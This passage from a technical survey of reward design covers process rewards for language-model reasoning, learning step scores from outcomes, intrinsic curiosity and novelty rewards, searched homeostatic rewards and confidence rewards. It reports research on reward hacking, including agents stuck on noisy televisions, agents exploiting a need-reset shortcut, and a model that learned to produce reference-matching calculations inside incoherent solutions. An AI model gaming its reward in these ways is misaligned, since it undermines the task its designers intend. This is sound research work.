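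People supplied the early process rewards by labelling steps. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) describe a 2022 comparison by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues on school mathematics problems. Training on final answers needed fewer labels but often produced "flaky" reasoning, while feedback on steps made reasoning errors much rarer. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a collection of solutions in which people had checked every step. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) consider such labels accurate but too expensive to collect on a large scale.

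A cheaper method estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from each step. Researchers stop a solution after a step, have a model complete it many times and count how often the final answer is right. If 12 of 16 completions succeed, the step scores 0.75. A faulty step can still score well if the model often notices the fault later and recovers.

Using these chances directly as rewards also repeats the mistake of the three-state example. Suppose a solution has three steps, after which the chance of success is 0.6, 0.9 and 1. Its rewards add up to 2.5, but a solution that writes out the second step three more times gets 5.2 without achieving anything extra. Rewarding progress, the change in the chance of success, fixes this. If the chance was 0.2 before the first step, both solutions earn 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8, since a repeated step earns nothing. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do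 We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove more generally that rewarding each step's progress, called its advantage, preserves the best policy whichever policy's chances of success are used, while rewarding the chances themselves can lead to a worse policy.

Whose chances to measure turns out to matter in practice. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, point out that a model's progress under its own policy adds nothing new, since an ordinary policy-gradient update already contains it. They therefore measure progress under a second policy, the prover. The credit for taking action a in state s becomes

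$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\,A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the model's own chance of success after the step, $A^\mu$ is the change in the prover's chance, and α sets how much the prover counts.

A prover that is too strong doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones, because it succeeds after either. Suppose a step raises the model's own chance of success from 10% to 30%, a gain of 20 percentage points. A prover that keeps the best of four attempts by the model goes from 34% to 76%, a gain of 42 points. With 32 attempts, the prover goes from 97% to nearly 100%, a gain of only about 3 points. A very weak prover is equally uninformative, because it fails whatever the step. A prover somewhat weaker than the model can still work if it succeeds after different steps than the model does.

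This method credits each step only for its own progress. If the update also added the progress of later steps, the prover's chances would cancel out, as potentials do, and the extra reward would have no effect on the average update. Crediting steps separately means that the shaping theorem no longer guarantees the result, so Setlur and colleagues require the prover's judgements to agree to some extent with the model's own. They trained Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on mathematics. Compared with a reward model that scored only complete solutions, progress rewards reached the same accuracy with five to six times fewer attempts, and final accuracy was more than 6% higher. Earlier automatic step scores had gained only 1–2%. The trained models also solved some hard problems that the original model had failed to solve even with a very large number of attempts, which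 bears on the dispute over whether reinforcement learning can add new abilities.

### Learning to judge steps from final results

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TIPS, a method for obtaining step scores without step labels. A language model is given a problem and somebody else's solution. It reasons about the solution, marks each step right or wrong, and then judges whether the answer is correct. The reward depends only on that final judgement. Checking the steps is a good way to judge the answer, so training strengthens the checking too.

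They tested the method on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

| Model | Source of its step scores | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Instructions only, no training | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human labels from PRM800K | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Estimated chance of success | 28.9 |
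| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Estimated chance of success, newer method | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Estimated chance of success and a stronger model's labels | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Final results only (TIPS) | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Final results only (TIPS) | 85.2 |

Most rows differ in both model and data, but the two Qwen3-4B-Instruct rows have the same starting model and matched data. Of these two, TIPS leads by 16 points. It needed only about 3,200 solutions, each with a label for the final answer.

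Fan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much the model's written reasoning must reveal about the steps:

$$\text{information about steps} \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The first term is the model's uncertainty about the result D before it starts reasoning. The second is the entropy of its error rate $P_e$, and the third is the uncertainty about the result that would remain if one knew which steps (Y) were right. Suppose half the solutions are correct and the model can't tell which before reasoning, so the first term is 1 bit. If it errs 5% of the time after reasoning, the second term is 0.29 bits. If the third term is 0.1 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 0.61 bits of information about the steps.

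The guarantee no longer holds if the model can guess the result from superficial features, or if individual steps are only weakly related to success. The results for agents are consistent with this. TIPS improved average accuracy in finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points in multi-step tasks with tools, where a wrong step often does no lasting harm.

### How much final results can reveal

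If a model can learn to judge steps from final results, perhaps end-of-task rewards already contain most of the information that process rewards would add. Jia and colleagues argue this mathematically. They assume every step has a hidden reward and the learner receives only the total for each attempt. If one attempt takes the key and totals 0.2, and another also opens the door and totals 0.4, the learner can infer that opening the door is worth 0.2. With many attempts, it can choose the step rewards whose sums best fit the totals, then train on them as if they had been observed.

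They prove that the error in the estimated return of any policy π is at most, up to a constant factor,

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where H is the number of steps in an attempt, n is the number of attempts, |ℛ| is the number of reward functions under consideration and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which π takes some action in some state more often than the recorded attempts do.

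Surprisingly, coverage of single steps is enough. Suppose that at each of ten steps, π takes an action that appears in half of the recorded attempts, independently of the other steps. The sequence π follows is then 1,024 times rarer in the data than under π, but each step is only twice as rare, so C is 2. Researchers had thought that learning from totals required coverage of whole sequences, which becomes hopeless as tasks get longer. Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of process rewards probably comes from shortcomings in current algorithms.

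The conclusion is weaker for long tasks because, under this bound, a task with ten times as many steps may need a thousand times as many attempts for the same accuracy. The recorded attempts must also already include the useful actions, so the result doesn't help an agent that has never taken them.

It also assumes that step rewards add up to the final score. A person who checks a solution may mark a step as wrong even though the answer is right, and the final score doesn't contain that information. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) stresses that someone who sees only final results can detect a bad step only if it changes how often attempts succeed. A label on the step would reveal the fault directly. Without one, if the step lowers the success rate from 50% to 49%, it takes about 39,000 attempts with the step and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual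 5% significance level.

### Experiments on answers and reasoning

These arguments concern how fast an agent learns its training task. A few experiments in 2026 varied the share of process reward, and some also tested agents on tasks outside training.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, trained a very small language model (107 million parameters) entirely on artificial stories about people who lend, sell and break objects. Deductive questions asked who had an object at the end. Abductive questions asked for an event missing from the story, which requires working backwards. The model was pretrained on short, simple stories, and GRPO then trained it on longer, more complicated ones. A correct answer earned a fixed reward, plus a second reward only if the model's written reasoning matched the reference. A wrong answer earned nothing.

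When the reward depended only on the answer, reinforcement learning lowered abductive performance with both training mixtures. Giving the reasoning a weight of 20% in the reward was enough to restore it, while deductive performance was best with a weight of 80%.

This result is weaker evidence for process rewards than it looks, because the test favoured them and the researchers trained only once with each setting. An answer counted as correct only if its reasoning also matched the reference, so a model trained on answers alone could lose marks for finding the right event by different reasoning.

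The paper's main experiments, which all used the 80% weight, are more informative about transfer because they tested the model on story lengths and complexities left out of its reinforcement learning. Three of the four kinds of reasoning kept roughly 50–70% of their gains on these stories. Abductive reasoning fell significantly below its starting level for six of the ten training mixtures and did not rise significantly for any. The largest fall, 17.9 points, was on short, simple stories, which were included in pretraining but not in the later training. The large process reward did not prevent this. Mixtures that covered a wider range of lengths and complexities generally did better.

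Palandye, Glick and Kaul trained a Qwen model with 500 million parameters on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Their process reward was the share of a solution's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for excessive length. They measured accuracy on 1,319 test problems and had 45 solutions checked for sound reasoning.

| Reward | Correct answers (%) | Sound reasoning (%) |
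|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33.1 | 56 |
| Answer only | 53.8 | 40 |
| 10% process, 90% answer | 49.3 | Not reported |
| 50% process, 50% answer | 57.4 | Not reported |
| 90% process, 10% answer | 61.1 | 60 |
| Process only | 63.7 | 22 |

The process reward improved answers by ten points over the answer-only reward, but its solutions were long, often contradicted themselves, and were the least sound of all. Palandye and colleagues nevertheless claim in their summary that process rewards made the steps more valid, which their own measurements support only for the 90% mixture. The process reward probably also contained much of the answer reward, since the last calculation in a reference solution normally gives the answer. Each result comes from a single training run, so the dip at 10% may be due to chance. Because the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems,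 the experiment doesn't measure transfer to a new kind of task.

### Equal in training, different elsewhere

Studies of critics did not compare how two agents that do equally well on the training task perform on other tasks. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) come closest to this comparison in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*. They removed one assumption from each of a set of university mathematics theorems, which made the statement false. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters had to give an example that satisfied the remaining assumptions but not the conclusion. A program checked each condition separately.

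One version of the training used a dense reward with partial credit. The model received up to 0.25 for satisfying the assumptions, 0.65 for violating the conclusion and 0.10 for the right format, and lost 0.30 if it gave up. The sparse version gave 1 for violating the conclusion and nothing for the rest. Both deducted 1 if the program couldn't read the answer. The results are percentages, averaged over four training runs for the trained models.

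| Test | Before training | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples (training task) | 30 | 49 | 46 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83 | 88 | 88 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 13 | 65 | 65 |
| College mathematics | 34 | 70 | 72 |
| Recognising true theorems, training instructions | 27 | 33 | 66 |
| Recognising true theorems, direct question | 36 | 71 | 75 |

The two rewards produced nearly equal results on the training task and on ordinary mathematics. (Much of the rise on MATH-500 came from learning to present answers in the expected form.) The exception was a test that kept the training instructions but used true theorems, so the right response was to state that no counterexample exists. The model trained with the sparse reward did so twice as often as the other model.

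Every training statement was false, so giving up was always wrong during training. Under the dense reward, a failed attempt that satisfied all the assumptions earned 0.35, while giving up in the right format incurred a penalty of 0.20. Under the sparse reward, both earned 0. The model trained with the dense reward therefore learned to almost always attempt an answer. It gave up on only 2% of the false statements in the test, compared with 10% for the other model. The dense reward helped on the training task but hurt on true theorems, where giving up is correct, much as the key bonus did harm once the door was already open.

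Zouak and colleagues blame the partial credit, but the dense reward also included the penalty for giving up. They didn't test the two separately, so the penalty may have caused much of the damage. When they asked directly whether a theorem was true, the difference shrank to four points and reversed in one of the four runs. Their dense reward also scored parts of one short answer rather than successive reasoning steps, so it only loosely resembles the scores that TIPS or a human checker would give.

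### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Working backwards through a long story can go wrong at many steps, and the final answer gives little indication of where. A counterexample is a single line, so there is hardly any credit to divide among steps, and a dense reward can add little except bias. Palandye's school problems fall in between, with two to eleven steps.

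Model size may also matter. The process reward helped most visibly in models with 107 million and 500 million parameters, which often fail to produce a sound chain of reasoning on their own. The 4-billion-parameter model already solved 30% of its training task before training, so it had plenty of successes to learn from. But none of these experiments varied model size while comparing rewards, and Setlur's largest model had 27 billion parameters, far more than any of these models.

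The quality of the step scores is probably the most important difference. In the artificial stories, a program had access to the exact reasoning that the test would require, so the process reward and the test measured the same thing. A match with a reference calculation is a cruder sign of good reasoning, and Palandye's model learned to produce matching calculations inside incoherent solutions. In the counterexample study, the checks were accurate (a mathematician reviewed 177 decisions and found 97.7% correct), but the rewards discouraged a response that the model needed elsewhere. Accurate step checks are therefore not enough for transfer, because the rewarded behaviour must also be right on the new task.

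## Intrinsic rewards and exploration

A designer who doesn't know which steps deserve a process reward can still add an intrinsic reward, usually to make the agent explore. Exploring helps the agent find a distant goal and might also prepare it for tasks outside its training.

### Novelty, needs and surprise

A novelty reward pays the agent for reaching situations unlike its earlier ones. The $1/\sqrt{n}$ bonus does this by counting visits, but in a game with detailed pictures hardly any screen appears twice, so almost every count stays at 1. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, measure distance instead:

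$$r_t = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k\text{-NN}} \rVert$$

Here $s_t$ is a shrunken copy of the current screen, and $s_t^{k\text{-NN}}$ is the $k$th most similar screen from earlier in the same rollout. The double bars denote how much the two images differ. An agent that keeps returning to the same room earns little intrinsic reward.

A homeostatic reward treats the agent as if it had needs, such as hunger, that certain events relieve. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, defines the reward as the fall in a total called the drive:

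$$V(h) = \sum_k w_k h_k^2, \qquad r_t = V(h_t) - V(h_{t+1})$$

Each need k has a level $h_k$ between 0 and 1 and a weight $w_k$. Fully relieving a need of weight 1 earns 0.25 if its level is 0.5 and 1 if its level is 1. Relieving it again earns nothing until the need has grown back. The formula resembles potential-based shaping, with the negative of the drive as the potential, so an agent can't earn an unlimited amount by repeating the same event.

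A prediction-error reward pays for surprise. The agent trains a model to predict what will happen next, and its reward depends on the probability p that the model gave to what actually happened:

$$r_t = -\log_2 p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

The agent receives a reward of 1 for an event with a predicted probability of one half, and 0 for an event with a predicted probability of 1. As the model improves, familiar places stop yielding reward, so the agent has a reason to go elsewhere.

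### How noise can trap an agent

Some events stay surprising no matter how long an agent watches them. If a television in the corner of the key-and-door grid shows random pictures, no model can learn to predict the next one, so an agent rewarded for surprise can get more reward by watching the television than by looking for the key. Yuri Burda and colleagues gave a curiosity-driven agent a television whose channel it could change. Metoyer recounts that the television drastically slowed learning, though some agents still learned to collect the task's reward.

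Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that the average surprise has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t] = I(s_t;\theta \mid \tau_t) + H(s_t \mid \tau_t, \theta)$$

Here θ stands for the unknown rules of the environment and $\tau_t$ for everything the agent has seen so far. The first term measures how much the agent learns about the rules from the new observation. The second measures the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew the rules perfectly.

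Suppose a door opens either with a push or with a key, and the agent's model assigns each a probability of 1/2. The agent earns 1 bit the first time it tries the door and nothing afterwards. If it watches a screen that shows heads or tails at random, it earns 1 bit at every step, so it can collect 100 bits in 100 steps without learning anything.

One remedy is to reward learning progress, the improvement in the model's prediction once it has learned from the observation:

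$$r_t = \log_2 p_{\text{after}}(s_t) - \log_2 p_{\text{before}}(s_t)$$

The random screen earns 0, but the door still earns 1 bit because the probability goes from one half to 1. However, the model has to be retrained after every observation to calculate the reward. Elmoznino and colleagues tried to avoid this with a pretrained model that adapts to new observations without changing its parameters. They prove that no reward calculated from finitely many of its predictions can measure information gain without bias in every environment. The approach works when the result of an action doesn't depend on the agent's current state, as in many scientific experiments.

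A novelty reward has the same weakness as a surprise reward. An agent can keep earning it by watching a screen of static, because the image always differs slightly from earlier ones. Homeostatic rewards limit this problem because once a need is satisfied, the agent earns no more reward for meeting it until the need grows again.

### Why exploring could help on new tasks

A novelty bonus can make an agent visit other states during training, and this may affect whether it learns the searching policy or the replaying policy, even though the bonus can't separate the two when both pass through the same states. Wider experience rules out many policies that fit only the best routes through the training tasks, such as a stored list of moves. If 50 layouts take 15 moves each, a network can succeed by storing 750 decisions. If exploring leads the agent into 100 situations in every layout, the network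 has to get 5,000 decisions right, and a general rule about keys and doors becomes easier to learn than the list.

*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) gives two related reasons why exploration can help an agent generalise. A detour that wastes time in one level may be the best route in another, so what the agent learns from it can be useful later. An agent on a new level also makes mistakes, which take it to places that a well-trained agent rarely visits. If it explored such places during training, it has learned how to recover.

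Exploration can also raise test scores by speeding up learning. Jiang and colleagues count this as better generalisation because they compare test scores after equal amounts of training.

### Early tests in games

Jiang and colleagues first compared two versions of an agent in a grid of 25 squares. The two did equally well in training, where they always started in one corner and had to reach another. In the test, they started in a third corner and had the same goal. Each version kept a table with a separate value for each move from each square, so nothing it learned about one square could carry over to another.

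One version of the agent normally made the move with the highest value and occasionally moved at random. The other chose the move that maximised

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

where Q is the learned value, t is the number of steps so far, N is how often the agent has made that move from that square, and c sets how much it explores. Both versions soon learned the best route in training. Over 100 runs, the second version reliably took the best route in the test as well, while the results of the first were much worse and varied widely. The bonus here affects only which moves the agent tries, not the rewards it learns to predict, so exploring doesn't change the task.

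However, *Explore-Go* points out that the agent could already reach the test corner during training. The exploring agent had in effect practised the test, which is useful but not the same as handling an unfamiliar situation. Exploring one state could also help the agent in another that it could never reach from there, because a neural network may represent the two similarly. *Explore-Go* attributes part of this benefit to the network learning a better representation of its inputs.

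For Procgen games, Jiang and colleagues trained several copies of the network's final layers and used their disagreement to measure the uncertainty in each action's estimated value. The agent favoured actions with uncertain values. On new levels, its median score was almost three times that of the same basic algorithm without this exploration. Both agents had equal training, so some of the gain may come from faster learning.

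A less obvious version of the television problem also appeared in the Procgen experiments. An agent is uncertain about a state's value partly because it doesn't know which level it is in, and revisiting the state doesn't remove that part of the uncertainty. Two methods that explored wherever total uncertainty was high did worse than a basic algorithm that used neither. The successful method used only the uncertainty that more experience could reduce.

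Zisselman and colleagues asked whether exploring is a skill that generalises. They trained some agents on the novelty reward alone and others on the task reward alone, using 200 levels of each game. The table shows how much each kind of agent's score on its own training reward fell on new levels.

| Game | Trained to explore (gap, %) | Trained on the task reward (gap, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7 | 38.8 |
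| Jumper | 8.5 | 27.5 |
| Miner | 4.3 | 13.1 |

They argue that earning the task reward requires one particular route through each maze, which an agent can memorise, while exploring a whole maze requires much the same behaviour everywhere, such as following the wall. But the exploring agent learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it ends the rollout and the agent then sees nothing new. A small generalisation gap in exploration therefore doesn't help with the task unless something else makes the agent go to the goal.

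Zisselman and colleagues built an agent, ExpGen, from one exploring network and ten networks trained separately on the task reward. When enough of the ten agree on an action, ExpGen takes it. When they disagree, it follows the exploring network for a few steps to try to reach a state where they agree again. PPO trains a single network on the task reward.

| Game | PPO, training levels | PPO, new levels | ExpGen, training levels | ExpGen, new levels |
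|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.6 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 6.1 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.4 |
| Jumper | 8.6 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| Plunder | 9.4 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 5.5 |

In Maze, the two methods perform almost equally well in training but very differently on new levels, so faster learning can't explain the difference. Using ten networks doesn't fully explain it either, because an earlier method that also used several networks, but acted more or less at random when they disagreed, scored only 6.6 on new mazes. ExpGen did not help in games such as Plunder, where the agent doesn't have to search for a route.

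ExpGen succeeds because it explores at test time. The ten networks never received a novelty reward, so the experiment doesn't show that such a reward makes a task policy generalise better. A single agent trained on a weighted sum of the task and novelty rewards outperformed PPO in Maze with one discount factor, but remained well behind ExpGen.

### The best reward for a limited learner

Curiosity and hunger raise the question of where intrinsic rewards come from in the first place. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the choice of reward as a search problem. Evolution judges an animal by its reproductive success, but the animal learns from food, pain and play. They separate the designer's objective, which they call fitness, from the reward the agent trains on, and define the optimal reward as

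$$r^* = \arg\max_r\ \mathbb{E}\left[F(\tau_r)\right]$$

where $\tau_r$ is the record of one whole lifetime of learning with reward r, F is the fitness of that lifetime, and the average covers all the environments the agent might be born into. This makes exact the distinction Byrnes drew between evolutionary success and the signal that trains one brain.

In their first experiment, the best reward differed from fitness itself. An agent lived for 75,000 steps in a grid of four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. It gained one point of fitness for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Water earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and the table shows the best.

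| State of the agent | Fitness | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The best reward function penalises thirst by 0.04 when the agent is hungry, which is nearly all the time. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one contained a penalty of this kind, but agents with too strong an incentive to avoid thirst didn't eat often enough. The penalty helps because the agent's lifetime is short. Given unlimited time, the agent would learn without it that drinking makes eating possible.

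In a second experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food, and in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of its life. The best reward made opening a box slightly better than doing nothing, even without food. Agents with this reward spent the first 10,000 steps practising on empty boxes, which an observer would probably call play, and could eat efficiently as soon as food appeared.

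This suggests a different way to carry knowledge between tasks, which is through the reward. The value function represented where food and water were in one environment, while the reward represented the fact that water helps in all of them. However, the search used the same kinds of environment as the evaluation, so the experiments don't show that an optimal reward works in unfamiliar ones.

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) used gradient descent to find a reward function, instead of testing thousands by trial and error. Their reward function was a neural network that took the agent's entire history as input, including earlier attempts. Each agent started with a random policy and learned only from this network's output. The researchers then adjusted the network to increase the total task reward that agents collected over a lifetime of many attempts.

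In one task, an invisible goal stayed in the same place throughout each lifetime but moved between lifetimes. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, then to go straight back to it. A hand-designed novelty bonus kept distracting the agent after it had found the goal. In another task, the rewards of two objects swapped every 250 attempts. The learned reward began to discourage the agent's current choice a few attempts before each swap, which helped the agent adapt faster.

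Zheng and colleagues also tested the learned reward on agents unlike those it was trained with. Some had their left and right moves swapped, along with up and down. Others had four extra diagonal moves or a different learning algorithm. All of them still learned from the reward, because it depends on what happens in the environment and not on which action the agent chose. A policy trained across many tasks did better than the learned reward when the agent was unchanged, but it did badly when the moves were reversed, because a policy carries over how to achieve a goal. The reward carries over only what to achieve, so each new agent has to learn how from the beginning. All these experiments used small grid worlds, and the test goals were of the same kinds as in training.

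### A searched reward on a held-out task

Metoyer tested whether a reward found by search would help with a task that the search had not used. Each candidate was a homeostatic reward with four needs, which the agent could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or opening or closing a door or box. Each need had a weight, a growth rate and an amount of relief, so each candidate consisted of twelve numbers.

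Metoyer used two search methods, each of which tried 120 candidate rewards. One drew candidates at random, while the other, an evolutionary method called CMA-ES, concentrated later candidates around earlier successes. Metoyer judged each candidate by training new agents on two grid tasks, DoorKey and UnlockPickup, which both involve a key and a door. After testing the leading candidates further, Metoyer kept one reward from each method. The search alone took 1,560 training runs. Metoyer published the protocol with every planned test in October 2026, before any search results existed, which rules out choosing the favourable comparisons afterwards.

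The held-out task, KeyCorridor, has several doors. The agent must get a key from a side room, then unlock the door in front of its target. The table shows the average success rate over all of training, with 20 runs per entry. A run counts as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time at the end of training.

| Reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (held out) | KeyCorridor runs solved |
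|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| With a novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| With the random-search reward | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| With the CMA-ES reward | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| With an earlier hand-designed reward | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

In the registered tests on the held-out task, the CMA-ES reward clearly beat the rewards in the first three rows. On the two tasks used in the search, it beat the task reward and the novelty bonus but not the random-search reward. Metoyer compared only one reward from each search method, so the results don't show which method is better.

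The last row limits how much one can claim for the search. On KeyCorridor, the hand-designed reward was given for exploring, picking up a key and opening the locked door, so its designer had already supplied the useful subgoals. On UnlockPickup, where it was given for pickups and doors in general, it did much worse than the CMA-ES reward. Metoyer suggests an untested explanation for why the CMA-ES reward fell short on KeyCorridor. That reward is given for only one door per rollout, so the agent may use it up on the side room's door before it gets to the locked one.

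Only the reward carried over to KeyCorridor. Every agent started untrained and practised on that task for two million steps, so the result shows that a reward chosen on some tasks can speed up learning on another. It doesn't show that agents trained with the reward do better on tasks they never practised. KeyCorridor was also the only held-out task, and it had the same keys and doors as the others.

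The final experiment added an action that reset every need to zero without penalty. Metoyer retrained agents on DoorKey using the CMA-ES reward, both with and without this action. With the reset action, the average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of solved runs from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. The success rate was also lower than the 0.286 that agents achieved with the task reward alone, though that comparison used different random seeds and wasn't among the registered tests.

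The way the reward is calculated helps to explain the collapse. All four needs start at 0.5, and the weights add up to 2.56, so the drive starts at 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. Pressing the reset once gives the agent this whole amount as reward. Three of the needs never grow back, so the agent then gets nothing extra for picking up the key or opening the door. An untrained agent chooses among seven actions and presses the reset after about seven steps on average, probably well before it finds the key.

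Late in training, the agents pressed the reset on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from random choice, so they had not simply learned to press it repeatedly. Their choices in general were still close to random. The need rewards can total at most 0.64 in a rollout, however often the agent presses. An agent therefore loses nothing by pressing once and then solving the task, but most agents never learned to do this.

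The search's environments had no reset action, so a reward that failed in this way scored as well as one that didn't. Metoyer recommends that designers select rewards in environments that include a wider range of tasks and the shortcuts they can foresee.

### Exploration bonuses for language models

A language model can explore by looking things up. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to prove mathematical statements with access to a textbook. The model could read the table of contents, search for keywords and open sections, but the solutions to the exercises were removed. A second model judged the finished proof.

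When the reward depended only on the proof, training made the model better at proofs but almost stopped it from opening the book. The researchers tried two additions. The exploration bonus increased the reward for a correct proof if the model had used the book at least once:

$$R = r + \beta\,\mathbf{1}[\text{correct proof and book used}]$$

Here r is 1 for a correct proof and −1 for a wrong one, and β fell from 1 to 0.25 during training. The model receives the bonus for looking something up whether or not the content is new to it, so this isn't a curiosity bonus in the strict sense.

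The other addition, step credit, is a form of process reward. An unchanged copy of the original model rated each use of the book, and wasteful uses received less credit. If a successful attempt had an advantage of 1 and consisted of one useful and one wasteful round of equal length, the useful round received a credit of 1.25 and the wasteful round 0.75.

The table shows the percentage of correct proofs on new problems. The familiar books were used in training. The unseen books covered subjects from training, and the unseen subjects were probability and statistics.

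| Training reward | Familiar books | Unseen books | Unseen subjects | Attempts that used the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33.9 | 65.2 | 56.8 | 36.9 |
| Correct proof only | 60.7 | 81.9 | 81.5 | 6.7 |
| With step credit | 64.0 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 7.0 |
| With exploration bonus | 61.8 | 83.9 | 84.4 | 79.9 |
| With both | 65.5 | 85.2 | 86.7 | 58.4 |

Step credit raised the score on familiar books by 3.3 points but made little difference on unseen books or subjects. The exploration bonus helped more with unfamiliar material, adding 1.1 points on familiar books, 2.0 on unseen books and 2.9 on unseen subjects. This pattern is consistent with step credit improving skill on the training material and exploration helping with the unfamiliar. But the test sets contained only 155 to 266 problems each, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance. The 5.2-point advantage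 on unseen subjects from using both additions is more convincing.

The gain on unseen subjects probably comes from the model's habit of opening books, which it needs in order to benefit from a book on any subject. In a separate test, the model trained with both additions scored 79.5% overall with the right book, 75.2% with another book on the same subject and 71.7% with none. It also improved by about two points on two tests of other kinds of work, finding information in documents and learning from supplied material. Kong and colleagues didn't run the partial versions on those two tests, so how much the bonus contributed to those gains is unknown.

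Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, use a true novelty reward, but pay it only for correct answers:

$$r_{\text{novel}} = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\left(1 - \max_{z'} \cos(z, z')\right)$$

Here z is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the solution, and z′ ranges over the representations of other solutions to the same problem. The cosine is 1 when two solutions have the same representation. A correct solution whose highest cosine with any other solution is 0.9 receives a reward of 0.1, and one whose highest cosine is 0.6 receives 0.4. Wrong answers receive no reward, so training does not push the model toward strange failures.

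The novelty reward helps most obviously on easy problems. GRPO alone provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group is correct, but the novelty reward still favours the unusual solutions. On six mathematics tests, it raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 4.0 points for single attempts and 4.2 for the best of 16, compared with GRPO alone. The full method, which also restarts hard problems from promising partial solutions, raised these scores by 4.9 and 6.8 points. With a different model, the gains were only 1.0 and 2.6 points. The novelty reward counteracts some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found, but Hu and colleagues trained and tested only on mathematics, so their results don't show whether the benefits transfer to other subjects.

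Prediction error can serve the same purpose inside a language model. In *CURIO*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a small network to predict how each token will change the model's internal state, and reward tokens whose effects the network predicts poorly. The bonus applies only where the model has departed from its most likely choices. The model trains on the open problem it is trying to solve, such as packing circles into a square, so most of the results concern better search rather than generalisation. In one task that is closer to a test of generalisation, the model wrote programs to clean up noisy biological data, and the researchers tested the programs on two datasets that played no part in selecting them. The curiosity bonus improved the main score on both datasets at every model size, by up to 10.8%. The researchers caution that a high prediction error doesn't prove that an idea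 is new or useful.

### Rewarding a model's own confidence

Other researchers reward a language model for confidence instead of novelty. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced the verifier in GRPO with a measure they call self-certainty:

$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(U \parallel p_t)$$

T is the number of tokens in the response, $p_t$ contains the model's probabilities for the next token, and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The formula doesn't include the correct answer. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 50% and 50% give a reward of 0, 90% and 10% give 0.51, and 99% and 1% give 1.61.

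Researchers trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems, rewarding it for confidence instead of correct answers. On mathematics tests it did almost as well as a model rewarded for correct answers. On a programming test that wasn't part of the training, its score rose from about 9% to 15%, a relative gain of 65%, while the other model didn't improve. On another test, which asks for the output of a program, it gained 76% and the other model gained 44%. The researchers concluded that rewarding confidence can transfer better than rewarding correct answers.

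There are reasons to doubt this. A low starting score makes a relative gain look large, and Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that most of the papers they checked had understated the starting score. A confidence reward, like a random one, may also just strengthen what the model already tends to do, which helps when its most confident answers are usually right.

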